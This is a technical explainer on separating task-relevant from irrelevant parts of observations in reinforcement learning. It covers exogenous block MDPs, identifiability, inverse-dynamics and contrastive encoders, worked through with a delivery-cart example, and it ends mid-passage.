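# Separating Task-Relevant from Task-Irrelevant Parts of an Observation, with and without Reward

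## What it means for part of an observation to be relevant

State representation learning is the branch of machine learning that turns raw sensor readings, most often camera images, into a compact description that an agent can use to choose its actions. An agent is any program that repeatedly chooses actions, such as a robot's controller. An image of a street contains many details that are irrelevant to the robot's next move, and a useful description keeps only the relevant ones. Researchers have defined relevance in several ways, and some of their terms conflict.

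Most of this work starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of repeated choice. At each time step, the agent takes an action and the world moves to a new state, with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. The agent also receives a numerical reward, and the rule that assigns rewards defines the task. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

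An agent with a camera receives an observation, such as a single image, rather than the state itself. The state is latent, which means that it generates the observation but never appears in it directly. An encoder is a learned function from an observation to a representation of the latent state.

A small example lets us quantify these distinctions. A camera hangs over a street with a delivery cart. The cart stands at one of 5 positions and has a lamp that it can set to one of 3 colours. A traffic light at a crossing shows red or green, and passing clouds cast one of 8 shadow patterns on the road. The cart receives a reward for reaching its destination and a penalty for crossing on red. The full latent state has 5 × 3 × 2 × 8 = 240 possible values.

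### Controllable and relevant are separate properties

A feature, meaning one latent variable, is controllable if its future value depends on the agent's actions, and exogenous if it evolves independently of them. A feature is relevant if the agent must know it to choose the best action for a given reward. Controllability is a property of the environment, so changing the task can change whether a feature is relevant without changing whether it is controllable. For example, if a customer started paying for the lamp at the door to be green, the lamp would become relevant even though it still worked the same way.

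The two properties give four combinations. *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) illustrates them with a person who opens a curtain to let in sunlight and scares off a bird, while a plane crosses the sky. *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applies the same four categories to driving.

| Combination | Delivery cart | Opening a curtain | Driving a car |
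|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable, relevant | Cart position | Curtain | Speed, position, direction |
| Controllable, irrelevant | Lamp colour | Bird | Music |
| Exogenous, relevant | Traffic light | Weather | Surrounding vehicles |
| Exogenous, irrelevant (a distractor) | Cloud pattern | Plane | Remote scenery |

The cart's controllable features take 5 × 3 = 15 joint values, and the exogenous features take 2 × 8 = 16. Only the cart's position and the traffic light matter for delivering without crossing on red, and together they take 5 × 2 = 10 values. Position is the only feature that is both controllable and relevant to this task. An encoder that keeps exactly what the cart controls therefore stores the useless lamp colour and omits the traffic light, so the policy cannot tell red from green.

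The weather in the curtain example fits its row only loosely. Sunshine raises the reward, but opening the curtain is the best action whatever the weather, so the person does not need to know the weather to act well. The traffic light differs because its effect depends on what the cart does, since the penalty applies only if the cart crosses. Wang and colleagues name traffic lights, and the wind when sailing, as uncontrollable things that an agent should not ignore. Liu and colleagues nevertheless object that Denoised MDPs base the policy on controllable, relevant variables alone, and *CausalDreamer* (2026), which adopts the four categories, repeats the objection. The objection is a fair criticism of Wang and colleagues' summary of their idea, but their formal model is more careful. It discards an uncontrollable variable only if that variable does not affect the controllable ones and its share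 of the reward is simply added to the rest.

The surrounding vehicles are hard to classify because definitions of controllability disagree about them. Liu and colleagues count a variable as uncontrollable when the latest action has no direct effect on it. This includes other drivers, though they note that those drivers still react when the agent's car cuts in. Under the earlier definition, the drivers are controllable because the agent's actions affect them a moment later through the car.

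### Why clouds are harder to ignore than sensor noise

Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of noise. One is independent at each time step, like camera grain. The other evolves over time but independently of the agent's actions, like geese walking about in the background. Grain in one frame carries no information about the next, so a model that learns by prediction gains nothing from storing it. The geese's positions in one frame do help to predict the next. They are therefore part of the state for the purpose of forecasting images, and a model that drops them forecasts worse.

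Keeping irrelevant parts of an observation can increase the number of states an agent has to learn. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2022) give the example of an agent walking beside a pond with ducks in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*. One earlier method trained a model to tell real transitions from made-up ones. The ducks' positions help with that, so the method creates a separate state for each arrangement of ducks, which Efroni and colleagues call under-abstraction. In the cart's street, this could mean learning all 240 states, and an agent exploring them would have to relearn what happens when it drives forward under each cloud pattern.

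A joint-embedding predictive model (JEPA) can learn to represent only irrelevant parts of an observation, even though it predicts the representation of a future observation instead of its pixels. The encoder produces both the forward model's input and its target, so training can make the target easy to predict. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) gives an example in which the background stays fixed within a video but differs between videos. If the encoder $g$ copies only the background, then $g(o_t) = g(o_{t+1}) = s$. A forward model that returns its input unchanged, $f(s,a) = s$, then has a prediction error of $\|s - s\|^2 = 0$ for any action $a$. The extra training terms that guard against a constant output are also zero, because the representation varies enough across videos. Training can therefore produce a representation that contains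 only the background.

Their experiment used 17-frame videos of a moving dot and tested whether a linear readout could recover the dot's position from the representation. The JEPA variants did well when the background noise changed at every frame and failed when it stayed fixed, even with a million training sequences. *H-JEPA* (2026) points out that the algebra shows only that an encoder with zero loss is possible, not that training favours it. The paper sets out to prove that training does favour it, without assuming Gaussian noise or an unchanging forward model. It also puts a clock or a fan in the same class as a static background, because their motion is so predictable that no frame adds new information.

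Between noise that changes at every frame and noise that never changes lies the range where clouds belong. Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, covered it by adding to every pixel noise with an adjustable memory. Measured as a deviation $n_t$ from its average, the noise follows

$$n_t = \alpha\,n_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;\varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is a fresh random draw with mean zero. At $\alpha = 0$ the noise is new in each frame, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is frozen for the whole video. They trained contrastive models, which learn to match a prediction to the true next frame and to tell that frame apart from others, called negatives. In the usual set-up the negatives come from other videos. For the moving dot, the error in reading off its position rose steadily with the noise's persistence until it was close to random guessing. A second architecture,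 trained on real footage of a pendulum, also failed under frozen noise.

Gulati and Nemenman then took the negatives from the same video. All the frames compared then share the frozen background, so it no longer helps to tell them apart, and the error under frozen noise fell to about that of a model trained on the true positions. This is good evidence that the shortcut caused the failure, though it comes from two very simple systems. One difficulty remained when the noise lasted about as long as the video, and longer videos reduced it but never removed it. How fast something changes is thus an unreliable guide to whether it matters, since clouds may well drift at the same pace as a cart drives.

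### The exogenous block MDP

Efroni and colleagues gave the problem the formal model that much of the later theory uses. It builds on the block MDP, in which a latent state $z$ generates an observation $x$ with probability $q(x \mid z)$. The block assumption is that no observation can come from two different latent states. If $q(x \mid z_1)$ and $q(x \mid z_2)$ are both above zero for some image $x$, then $z_1$ and $z_2$ must be the same state. One state may still produce endlessly many images, which is how the model accommodates camera grain. The assumption only guarantees that a perfect decoder could read the state off any single image.

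An exogenous block MDP (Ex-BMDP) is a block MDP whose latent state splits into two parts, $z = (s, e)$, an endogenous state $s$ and an exogenous state $e$. The two start out independently of each other, and they also move separately:

$$T(z' \mid z, a) = T(s' \mid s, a)\,T(e' \mid e).$$

The action $a$ appears only in the first factor, so it does not affect $e$. The factors share no variables, so neither part influences the other. Under the block assumption, one function maps each image to $s$ and another maps it to $e$. For the cart, $s$ consists of position and lamp colour and takes 15 values, and $e$ consists of traffic light and cloud pattern and takes 16.

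The equation alone does not determine this split, because it also holds when all 240 values are counted as endogenous and $e$ is empty. Authors therefore ask for the smallest $s$ that satisfies the equation. For example, *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) describes the endogenous states as the minimal information necessary to control the agent.

The block assumption is hard to satisfy in practice. If a van stops between the camera and the traffic light, red and green can produce the same image, and no encoder of single images can recover the difference. *CF-JEPA* (2026) splits the state into a controllable and an uncontrollable part and uses only the controllable one. It reports that this split works well for extraneous background but could not handle something that blocks the view of the task itself.

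Efroni and colleagues describe the exogenous state as having no effect on the agent's task, and Misra and colleagues write the reward as a function of $s$ and $a$ alone. The cart example satisfies the equation for the transitions, since the light changes on its own schedule and does not physically stop the cart. It violates the condition on the reward, because the penalty depends on the light. Theorems about recovering $s$ from observations and actions still apply, since they concern only the transitions, but the recovered $s$ is not sufficient for the task because it omits the light.

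### Where the wind belongs

An older and looser definition of "exogenous" remains in use. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, require only that the exogenous part evolve by itself. It may influence the endogenous part. In the notation above (theirs uses the letter $e$ for the endogenous part) the transitions become

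$$T(z' \mid z, a) = T(s' \mid s, e, a)\,T(e' \mid e).$$

The only change is the additional $e$ in the first factor. Suppose wind also pushes the cart. The wind is either calm or gusty, and a flag by the road shows which, so the full state grows to 480 values. No action changes the wind, so it is exogenous under the looser definition. The exogenous part then has 2 × 2 × 8 = 32 values, and the endogenous part still has 15. In an Ex-BMDP, the wind must be in $s$ with position and lamp because it affects where the cart ends up, so $s$ has 30 values and $e$ still has 16.

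*Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) states the difference explicitly and calls the Ex-BMDP the stricter of the two. The paper's endogenous state includes whatever affects the agent's control, such as an obstacle in the way of a robot arm. Only things that can never interact with the agent count as exogenous, such as the cars beyond the barrier on a divided freeway.

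Using separate terms for a single feature and for a part of the state makes the clash easier to handle. The wind is an exogenous feature because it evolves independently of the agent's actions. It also belongs to the endogenous part of the state, which consists of the controllable features and whatever influences how they change.

The definition a paper uses determines which parts of an observation can be safely discarded. Operations research papers tend to use the looser definition. In *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026), customer demand is exogenous and the stock on hand is endogenous, but demand reduces the stock, so a shop that discarded its exogenous variables would have to order without information about demand.

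The strict definition can force irrelevant parts of the observation into $s$. If the same wind also drives the clouds, they depend on something in $s$. The Ex-BMDP forbids this for anything in $e$, so the clouds have to move into $s$ too. The endogenous part grows to 5 × 3 × 2 × 8 = 240 values and only the traffic light is left in $e$, even though the cart still has no use for the clouds. Wang and colleagues note a similar effect in their model, where a process that drives both signal and noise can force all three into one block, although they add that the signal and its driver would be enough for control. This is probably a common way for the strict model to fail outdoors, where weather affects many things at once.

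### Recovering a variable and recovering a block

Whether any method can find these parts depends on whether they are identifiable. A latent quantity is identifiable if, given unlimited data, the distribution of the data determines it up to a stated harmless relabelling. Relabelling is unavoidable because an encoder may number the cart's positions in any order, and nothing in a recording would make one order more correct than another.

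*From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that without identifiability, two models, $o = f(s)$ and $o = \hat f(\hat s)$, can fit the observations equally well while their latent states differ by an arbitrary transformation, $\hat s = \phi(s)$. The learned variables then need not correspond to anything real, and more data or computing power does not help. Identifiability guarantees this correspondence only in the limit of infinite data, and does not establish how many hours of video a method needs.

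Results differ in how much relabelling they allow. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) sets out the two usual standards. Under the stronger one, each learned variable $Z_j$ matches one true variable, apart from the order of the variables and an invertible change of scale:

$$Z_j = \psi_j\bigl(Z^*_{\pi(j)}\bigr).$$

The weaker standard groups the variables into blocks and requires only that each learned block be an invertible function of one true block:

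$$Z_{B_k} = \Psi_k\bigl(Z^*_{B_{\pi(k)}}\bigr).$$

For the cart, block recovery of the endogenous part means that the encoder has 15 codes, one for each pair of position and lamp colour. The codes can be assigned to the pairs in any of 15! ways, about 1.3 trillion. Recovering the individual variables means that one component of the code gives the position and another gives the lamp colour, which leaves only 5! × 3! = 720 ways to number their values. Block recovery fails if the encoder gives two pairs the same code, which is over-abstraction. It also fails if the encoder gives each pair a different code for each cloud pattern, which makes 120 codes instead of 15.

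Liu and colleagues argue that blocks are enough for learning a policy, and that seems right if the aim is to leave out the clouds. But working out what would happen at the same position with another lamp colour requires the individual variables.

A method can be guaranteed to recover the whole state without separating its relevant and irrelevant parts. *DSReg* (2026) discusses LeJEPA, which, under Gaussian assumptions, identifies the latent state up to a linear transformation, $\hat z = Az$. No information is lost, but each coordinate of $\hat z$ may mix the cart's position with the state of the sky. If the block assumption holds, the raw image also retains the whole state, but it doesn't separate the two parts.

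Images alone are generally not enough to recover the variables that produced them. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) cite the classical result that the true variables cannot be recovered from independent samples of a general nonlinear mixture without further assumptions, even if the variables are independent of one another. Their theorem uses extra information in the form of paired views, in which one block of variables stays the same while others change, and it recovers the unchanging block up to an invertible map. A recording of the cart provides different extra information, namely the order of the frames and the action taken between them.

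## What observations and actions can determine, and what they cannot

The least informative data set is a set of single images in no particular order, with no record of the cart's actions. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for latent variables in such data by assuming that they are independent of one another and searching for independent variables that could have produced the images. It works if each observation is a linear mixture of the variables and the variables do not follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. It fails for nonlinear mixtures. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions unless one restricts the mixing function.

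### Why images alone are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version of this result for disentanglement, the aim that each coordinate of a representation should follow one latent variable. Let $z$ be a latent vector with at least two coordinates, all continuous and independent. Their theorem states that there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, although every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$:

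$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i, j \text{ and almost all } z.$$

If one generator can produce the images from $z$, another can produce them from $\hat z = f(z)$ by first undoing $f$. Both produce the same images with the same frequencies, but a representation that is disentangled with respect to $z$ is entangled with respect to $\hat z$.

The proof relies on a symmetry of the Gaussian distribution. The density of two independent standard Gaussian variables depends only on $z_1^2 + z_2^2$, the squared distance from the origin, so a rotation leaves it unchanged. Other distributions lack this symmetry, so the proof converts them to Gaussians and back:

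1. Replace each coordinate by its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile to the corresponding value of a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate the resulting vector so that every coordinate mixes with every other.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

Suppose that the cart's distance along the road and the cloudiness of the sky are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Converting each to a standard Gaussian value, rotating the pair by 45 degrees, and converting back gives two new variables that are also independent and uniform. When the distance is 0.50 and the cloudiness is 0.84, the Gaussian values are (0, 1), the rotation gives (−0.71, 0.71), and converting back gives (0.24, 0.76). If the cart now moves to 0.84 under the same sky, the new variables become (0.50, 0.92). Both have changed, although only the cart moved.

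Discrete states have the same problem. If all 240 states of the street are equally likely, then however we divide them into 15 groups of 16 and number the members of each group, the group number is independent of the number within the group. One of these divisions separates the cart from its surroundings, but the collection of images gives no reason to prefer it.

Locatello and colleagues also tested then-current methods, training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image data sets. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without the true labels. They accept that real images may have structure that a method can exploit. But the method's built-in preferences must match that structure, and researchers cannot confirm the match from the images alone.

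### What the order of the frames adds

The impossibility proofs assume independent samples, but video frames depend on one another. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews how this dependence helps identify the latent variables. If two latent variables evolve independently, the present value of one is independent of every past value of the other. This gives one condition for each time delay, and a rotation of the pair may violate some of these conditions.

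For example, let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be standard Gaussian variables whose correlations with their own values $\tau$ steps earlier are $\rho_1^\tau$ and $\rho_2^\tau$. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the correlation between one new variable and the other's value $\tau$ steps earlier is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\rho_1^\tau - \rho_2^\tau\right).$$

With $\rho_1 = 0.9$ and $\rho_2 = 0.5$, this is 0.2 after one step, which shows that the pair is rotated. With $\rho_1 = \rho_2$ it is zero at every delay, so clouds that drift at the same pace as the cart would remain mixed with it. An early identifiability proof therefore required every variable to have a different pattern of correlation over time, a requirement that Hyvärinen and colleagues consider unrealistic in many cases. Later proofs allow equal patterns if the variables depend strongly enough on their past and are sufficiently non-Gaussian.

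Another solution uses data in labelled segments, such as recordings from different days, across which the distributions of the latent variables differ. The variables must be independent within each segment, so each additional segment adds conditions that the recovered variables must satisfy. The label can be time or any other observed variable that changes the distributions enough. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) relies on such results for data from several environments.

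Time order can separate the cart from the clouds, but it doesn't show which of them the agent controls. A video of a lamp that an agent switches at random looks the same as a video of a lamp that switches itself at random.

### Actions show what the agent controls

Controllability is a property of the transition law, $T(z' \mid z, a)$. Unlimited data with recorded actions determine the probability of each next image given the current image and action, for every image-action pair that occurs in the data. One can therefore compare what follows the same image after two different actions. In an Ex-BMDP, the choice of action can affect only the endogenous part of the next state. If the cart drives forward instead of waiting, its next position changes, but the traffic light is equally likely to turn green in both cases.

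The comparison requires data with different actions in the same situation. If the recorded driver always waits on red and drives on green, the data also fit a world in which the light moves the cart and the driver's actions do nothing, so that the whole state is exogenous. A few attempts to drive on red would rule this out. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) therefore assumes that the data include every action in every observation, and that the policy that collected the data ignored the exogenous state. Choosing actions at random satisfies both assumptions if the recording is long enough and covers all the starting conditions.

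A policy that reacts to the exogenous state can also produce misleading correlations. Efroni and colleagues give an example with two binary variables. A coin flip sets the exogenous variable, which then stays fixed. The endogenous variable starts at 1, and the agent switches it to 0 exactly when the exogenous variable is 1. After one step the two variables always differ, although neither influences the other's transitions. Similarly, a correlation between the cart's movement and the traffic light may come entirely from the driver's habits.

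If nobody recorded the actions, videos from drivers with different habits can partly replace them. For a policy $\pi$ that ignores the exogenous state, averaging over its actions gives

$$P_\pi(s', e' \mid s, e) = \Bigl[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,T(s' \mid s,a)\Bigr]\,T(e' \mid e).$$

Only the factor in brackets can change from one driver to the next, so the driver's name works like the segment label described above. A feature that every driver handles the same way still looks exogenous. For example, if all the drivers switch the lamp equally often, their videos provide no evidence that they control it.

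### Two valid ways to split the same street

Even unlimited data with every action recorded may leave more than one valid split. Levine and colleagues show this with four observations, and the street can reproduce their example. Replace the cart's three-colour lamp with one that is either on ($s = 1$) or off ($s = 0$), with a single button that toggles it. Beside the road, a warning light $c$ blinks on and off in a fixed rhythm. With $a = 1$ for pressing the button and all sums taken modulo 2,

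$$s' = s + a, \qquad c' = c + 1.$$

The obvious split makes the lamp endogenous and the blinker exogenous. But consider $m = s + c$, which is 0 when the two lights match and 1 when they differ. Its next value is

$$m' = s' + c' = s + a + c + 1 = m + a + 1,$$

which depends only on $m$ and the action. Pressing the button preserves a match, because both lights change, and leaving the button alone breaks it. The pair $(m, c)$ therefore satisfies the definition as well as $(s, c)$ does.

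The two splits group the images differently, so they differ in more than the names of the states. An encoder for $s$ gives the same code to both images in which the lamp is on. An encoder for $m$ gives those two images different codes, and it gives the same code to the image with both lights on and the image with both lights off.

The original definition also requires the two parts to start independently of each other. Both pairs meet this condition if the lamp is equally likely to start on or off, whatever the blinker is doing. Otherwise, the condition can exclude one of the pairs. Levine and colleagues drop it because it can make the endogenous part needlessly large. In one of their examples, which has ten observations, the endogenous part needs five states without the condition and ten with it.

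The ambiguity disappears if the blinker is random. Let $c' = c + n$, where $n$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Then $m' = m + a + n$, so the same random draw affects both $m$ and $c$. When the agent doesn't press the button, both variables flip with probability $p$. If they changed independently, as the definition requires, both would flip with probability $p^2$. For a fair coin these probabilities are 1/2 and 1/4, which enough data will distinguish. There are only three ways to divide the four images into two pairs: by lamp, by blinker or by match. The button doesn't affect the blinker, and the shared random draw rules out the match, so the division by lamp is the only one left.

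The values $p$ and $p^2$ are equal when $p$ is 1 (the regular blinker) and when $p$ is 0 (a light that never changes). A frozen background can therefore cause the same ambiguity as a clock. *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory* (2024) excludes both cases by assuming that the exogenous state can reach any value from any other and does not move in a fixed cycle.

The example also depends on the toggle, which has the same effect whether the lamp is on or off. If one button turned the lamp on and another turned it off, the lamp would follow $s' = a$, so $m' = a + c + 1$ would depend on the blinker and only the lamp would qualify. A robot that turns on the spot has the same symmetry as the toggle, because a ten-degree turn has the same effect from every heading. If each recording has its own fixed background, an encoder could measure the heading from a different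 zero in each one and still satisfy the definition. Fixed backgrounds are common in recordings, so this form of the problem probably matters most in practice.

Requiring the smallest endogenous part rules out the trivial split in which every state is endogenous, but it does not distinguish between $s$ and $m$, because each has two values. Levine and colleagues note that Lamb and colleagues implicitly assumed a unique answer. Levine and colleagues require only an encoder from any valid split with the fewest endogenous states. Their method, ACDF, provably finds one under their assumptions.

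The choice between $s$ and $m$ can greatly affect how well the agent performs. Suppose a customer pays for every step the lamp is on, and both lights start at random. An agent that sees $s$ can keep the lamp on, but one that chooses its actions from $m$ alone has the lamp on half the time on average, whatever it does, because $m$ carries no information about the lamp unless the agent also knows the blinker's state.

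### Why relevance needs a reward

Observations and actions do not determine which reward the agent will receive. The probability of a recording of $H$ steps, together with its latent states, is

$$\mu(z_1)\prod_{t=1}^{H} q(o_t \mid z_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid o_t)\prod_{t=1}^{H-1} T(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t),$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the first state. The reward does not appear in this expression. Under the same policy, two tasks that differ only in their rewards therefore produce recordings with the same distribution.

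For example, return to the street with the three-colour lamp, and let the traffic light be a fair coin flip at every step. One reward pays for reaching the destination and ignores the light. Another pays 1 whenever the cart sets its lamp to the light's current colour. The same recordings are compatible with both. Under the first reward, a representation without the light loses nothing. Under the second, an agent without the light that chooses red with probability $r$ and green otherwise earns

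$$\tfrac{1}{2}r + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-r) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

per step. An agent that sees the light earns 1. Over 100 steps the difference is 50 against 100, and remembering earlier colours doesn't help because each flip is new.

A similar reward exists for any two states that an encoder merges. Suppose that two latent states share a code and occur with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ when a reward is available. Let the reward be 1 for one action in the first state, 1 for a different action in the second, and 0 otherwise. An agent that can tell the states apart can expect a reward of $p_1 + p_2$, while an agent that acts on the code alone can expect at most the larger of $p_1$ and $p_2$.

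A representation that works for every reward must therefore keep the whole latent state, including all eight cloud patterns. Customers are unlikely to want a cart rewarded for matching its lamp to the clouds, but the recordings contain no information about what customers want. The representation must keep even more if the reward can depend on image details that the latent state does not determine. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) defines the Ex-BMDP with a reward that is a function of the whole observation, so even camera grain could matter to some task.

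Without a reward, one can justify keeping everything in an observation or, if relevance is defined through rewards, keeping nothing. One method that defines relevance this way is bisimulation, which merges two states if each action earns the same reward in both and leads to the same merged states with the same probabilities. Efroni and colleagues prove that if the reward is zero in every state the agent has visited, merging all of them into a single state meets these conditions.

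Recorded actions contain some information about the task if the person who chose them was pursuing it. If a driver waits at every red light, that is evidence that the light matters. But as the earlier example showed, recordings of this driver can't show what would happen if the cart drove on red. Random actions are better for finding out what the agent controls, but they provide no information about what matters for the task.

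### When the endogenous part is enough

If all future rewards depend only on the endogenous part, the agent can discard the rest. Efroni and colleagues prove this by working backwards from the last step. Let $Q_h(s,e,a)$ be the highest total reward that an agent can expect from step $h$ onwards if it starts with action $a$. At the last step this is just the reward $r(s,a)$, which does not depend on $e$. If the value at step $h+1$ does not depend on $e$ either, then

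$$Q_h(s,e,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q_{h+1}(s',a')\,\sum_{e'} T(e' \mid e).$$

The last sum is 1 because it adds the probabilities of all possible next exogenous states. The exogenous state therefore drops out at every step, and some optimal policy depends only on $s$.

*DMC-VB* (2024), a benchmark for control from images with visual distractors, builds this condition into its model. The exogenous part of its simulated control tasks consists of the camera viewpoint, the background and the agent's colour, none of which can influence the reward. This is reasonable for those tasks, but it means the benchmark cannot test whether an encoder would discard exogenous information that does affect reward, such as the state of a traffic light.

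Whether the condition holds also depends on the chosen split. A reward for keeping the toggle lamp on depends only on the endogenous part if that part is $s$, but not if it is $m$. An encoder can therefore satisfy the formal definition and still fail on a reward that concerns only something the agent controls.

The endogenous part is useful for exploration even when the reward depends on exogenous features. To learn about a new reward, an agent has to visit the situations where it might receive one. Efroni and colleagues show that, because no action influences the exogenous state, the policies that are best at reaching each endogenous state are also best at reaching each combination of endogenous and exogenous states. For the original street, 15 policies per time step are enough to cover all 240 states. The agent can explore with the small representation, but if the reward depends on the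 light, it then has to learn how to act from full observations.

### What removes each ambiguity

Rewards or task labels identify the task, but a model may still connect the task to more latent variables than necessary. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, task labels combined with a preference for few such connections (sparsity) make it possible to recover the relevant variables as a block. The table lists this ambiguity and the others, with the information that removes each.

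| Ambiguity | Example in the street | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent variables are mixed together | Cart position blended with cloudiness | Order of the frames, or a label that marks changes in the distributions, under further conditions |
| A feature could be controllable or exogenous | A lamp that the cart switches, or one that switches itself | Recorded actions, with different actions in the same situation; without recorded actions, videos from differing policies |
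| The endogenous part is larger than necessary | All 240 states counted as endogenous | Choosing the smallest endogenous part |
| An endogenous variable is combined with a clock or a fixed background | "Lamp on" or "lamp matches blinker" | Randomness in the exogenous feature, or a reward that depends on only one of the two candidates |
| A feature could be relevant or irrelevant | Traffic light, cloud pattern | Rewards or task labels |
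| The model connects a task to too many variables | Cloud pattern kept along with the traffic light | Sparsity, in addition to task labels |

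## Finding the controllable state by predicting actions

Recorded actions can show what an agent controls, but an encoder needs a training task to learn this information. A common choice is to train an inverse model, which predicts the action from an earlier and a later observation. If one image shows the cart at position 2 and the next shows it at position 3, the cart must have driven forward. The clouds don't help predict the action, so the encoder can omit them and the inverse model can still predict perfectly.

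Let $x_t$ be the observation at time $t$, $a_t$ the action that follows it and $\phi$ the encoder. The one-step version trains the encoder together with a predictor $p$ to minimise

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p\bigl(a_t \mid \phi(x_t), \phi(x_{t+1})\bigr)\bigr],$$

which is small when the predictor gives the true action a high probability. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) traces this approach to the Intrinsic Curiosity Module of 2017, which used the encoder to compute an artificial reward for exploring. That system also had a forward model, but only the inverse loss trained its encoder. The one-step loss remains in use. For example, *EnvRL* (2026) adds it to an agent's training alongside a loss for predicting the next state.

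### Why exogenous features drop out

Take two observations $x$ and $x'$ that are $k$ steps apart in an Ex-BMDP. Their endogenous states are $s$ and $s'$, and their exogenous states are $e$ and $e'$. The agent takes action $a$ after $x$ and then follows its policy $\pi$. If the policy ignores the exogenous state, the probability of the later observation splits into three factors:

$$P(x' \mid x, a, k) = q(x' \mid s', e')\;P(s' \mid s, a, k)\;P(e' \mid e, k).$$

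Bayes' rule turns this into the probability of the action given both observations:

$$P(a \mid x, x', k) = \frac{P(x' \mid x, a, k)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_b P(x' \mid x, b, k)\,\pi(b \mid s)}.$$

The factors $q(x' \mid s', e')$ and $P(e' \mid e, k)$ do not depend on the action. They appear in the numerator and in every term of the sum, so they cancel:

$$P(a \mid x, x', k) = \frac{P(s' \mid s, a, k)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_b P(s' \mid s, b, k)\,\pi(b \mid s)} = P(a \mid s, s', k).$$

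Lamb and colleagues give this proof, which builds on a similar result by Efroni and colleagues. The proof holds however complicated the exogenous process is, and it does not require modeling that process.

For a numerical example, suppose that the cart either waits or tries to drive forward, with equal probability, and that its wheels slip in 10% of attempts. The next image shows the cart in the same place, while the traffic light has changed from red to green, which happens with probability 0.3. The probability that the cart tried to drive is

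$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 1 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.1}{1.1} \approx 0.09.$$

Any other non-zero probability for the light's change would give the same answer.

The result changes if the driver obeys the light. If the cart hasn't moved, a green light in the first image means the driver tried to drive and slipped, while a red light means the driver waited. The encoder now needs to store the light as well as the position to predict the action perfectly, so training favours keeping the light. Over several steps, the later actions must not depend on the exogenous state either, because otherwise the cart's final position carries information about the light.

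*Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) notes that a version of multi-step action prediction it adapted to continuous control remains vulnerable to distractors that vary together with features the agent influences. The paper's own method avoids this problem by replacing the original policy with randomised actions.

The cancellation shows that the encoder does not need the exogenous state, but an encoder that copies the whole image allows equally good predictions. Training needs a further constraint, such as a limit on the number of codes, to make the encoder discard the clouds.

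### What one-step prediction merges

Predicting the action between consecutive observations may not require the encoder to capture the full controllable state. Suppose the cart drives on a ring road with six numbered stops and can move forward one stop, move back one stop or wait. Suppose also that the encoder gives stops 1 and 4 the code A, stops 2 and 5 the code B, and stops 3 and 6 the code C. If the code stays the same, the cart waited. A change from A to B, B to C or C to A means it moved forward, and any other change means it moved back. The prediction is perfect, even though the encoder cannot tell opposite stops apart.

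This is over-abstraction, and a preference for fewer codes makes it more likely, because three codes do as well as six. Opposite stops can share a code because the cart cannot reach both from the same stop in one action. Efroni and colleagues prove that two states with no common predecessor can always share a code without making one-step prediction worse. Over-abstraction occurs even in their example, which is fully deterministic and has a fixed starting state.

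Looking two steps ahead solves the problem on the ring. From stop 1, the cart can reach stop 3 in two steps only by moving forward twice, so the first action must be forward. It can reach stop 6 by moving back and waiting, in either order, so if the cart acts at random, the first action is equally likely to be back or wait. With the three-code encoder, both trips run from A to C and all three first actions are equally likely, so the encoder now loses information that the predictor needs.

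Merging states can harm exploration. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Henaff and colleagues, 2019) considers an agent that learns one policy for reaching each code. On the ring, an agent that starts at stop 1 can reach code A by waiting, so it might never learn to reach stop 4. Merging can also reduce reward, as shown earlier. In an example from *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021), planning with a representation that is optimal for action prediction earns 0.5 instead of 1.0.

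These are worst cases, and Misra and colleagues point out that they do not prove such methods work badly in practice. But the same kind of merger has occurred on a real robot, as described below.

### Why contrastive learning and reconstruction keep the clouds

The method that creates a separate state for each arrangement of ducks is HOMER, an exploration algorithm by Misra and colleagues that uses temporal contrastive learning. Its classifier learns to tell real transitions $(x, a, x')$ from impostors, whose final observation comes from a different transition. If real and impostor examples are equally common, the best possible classifier gives a transition the following probability of being real:

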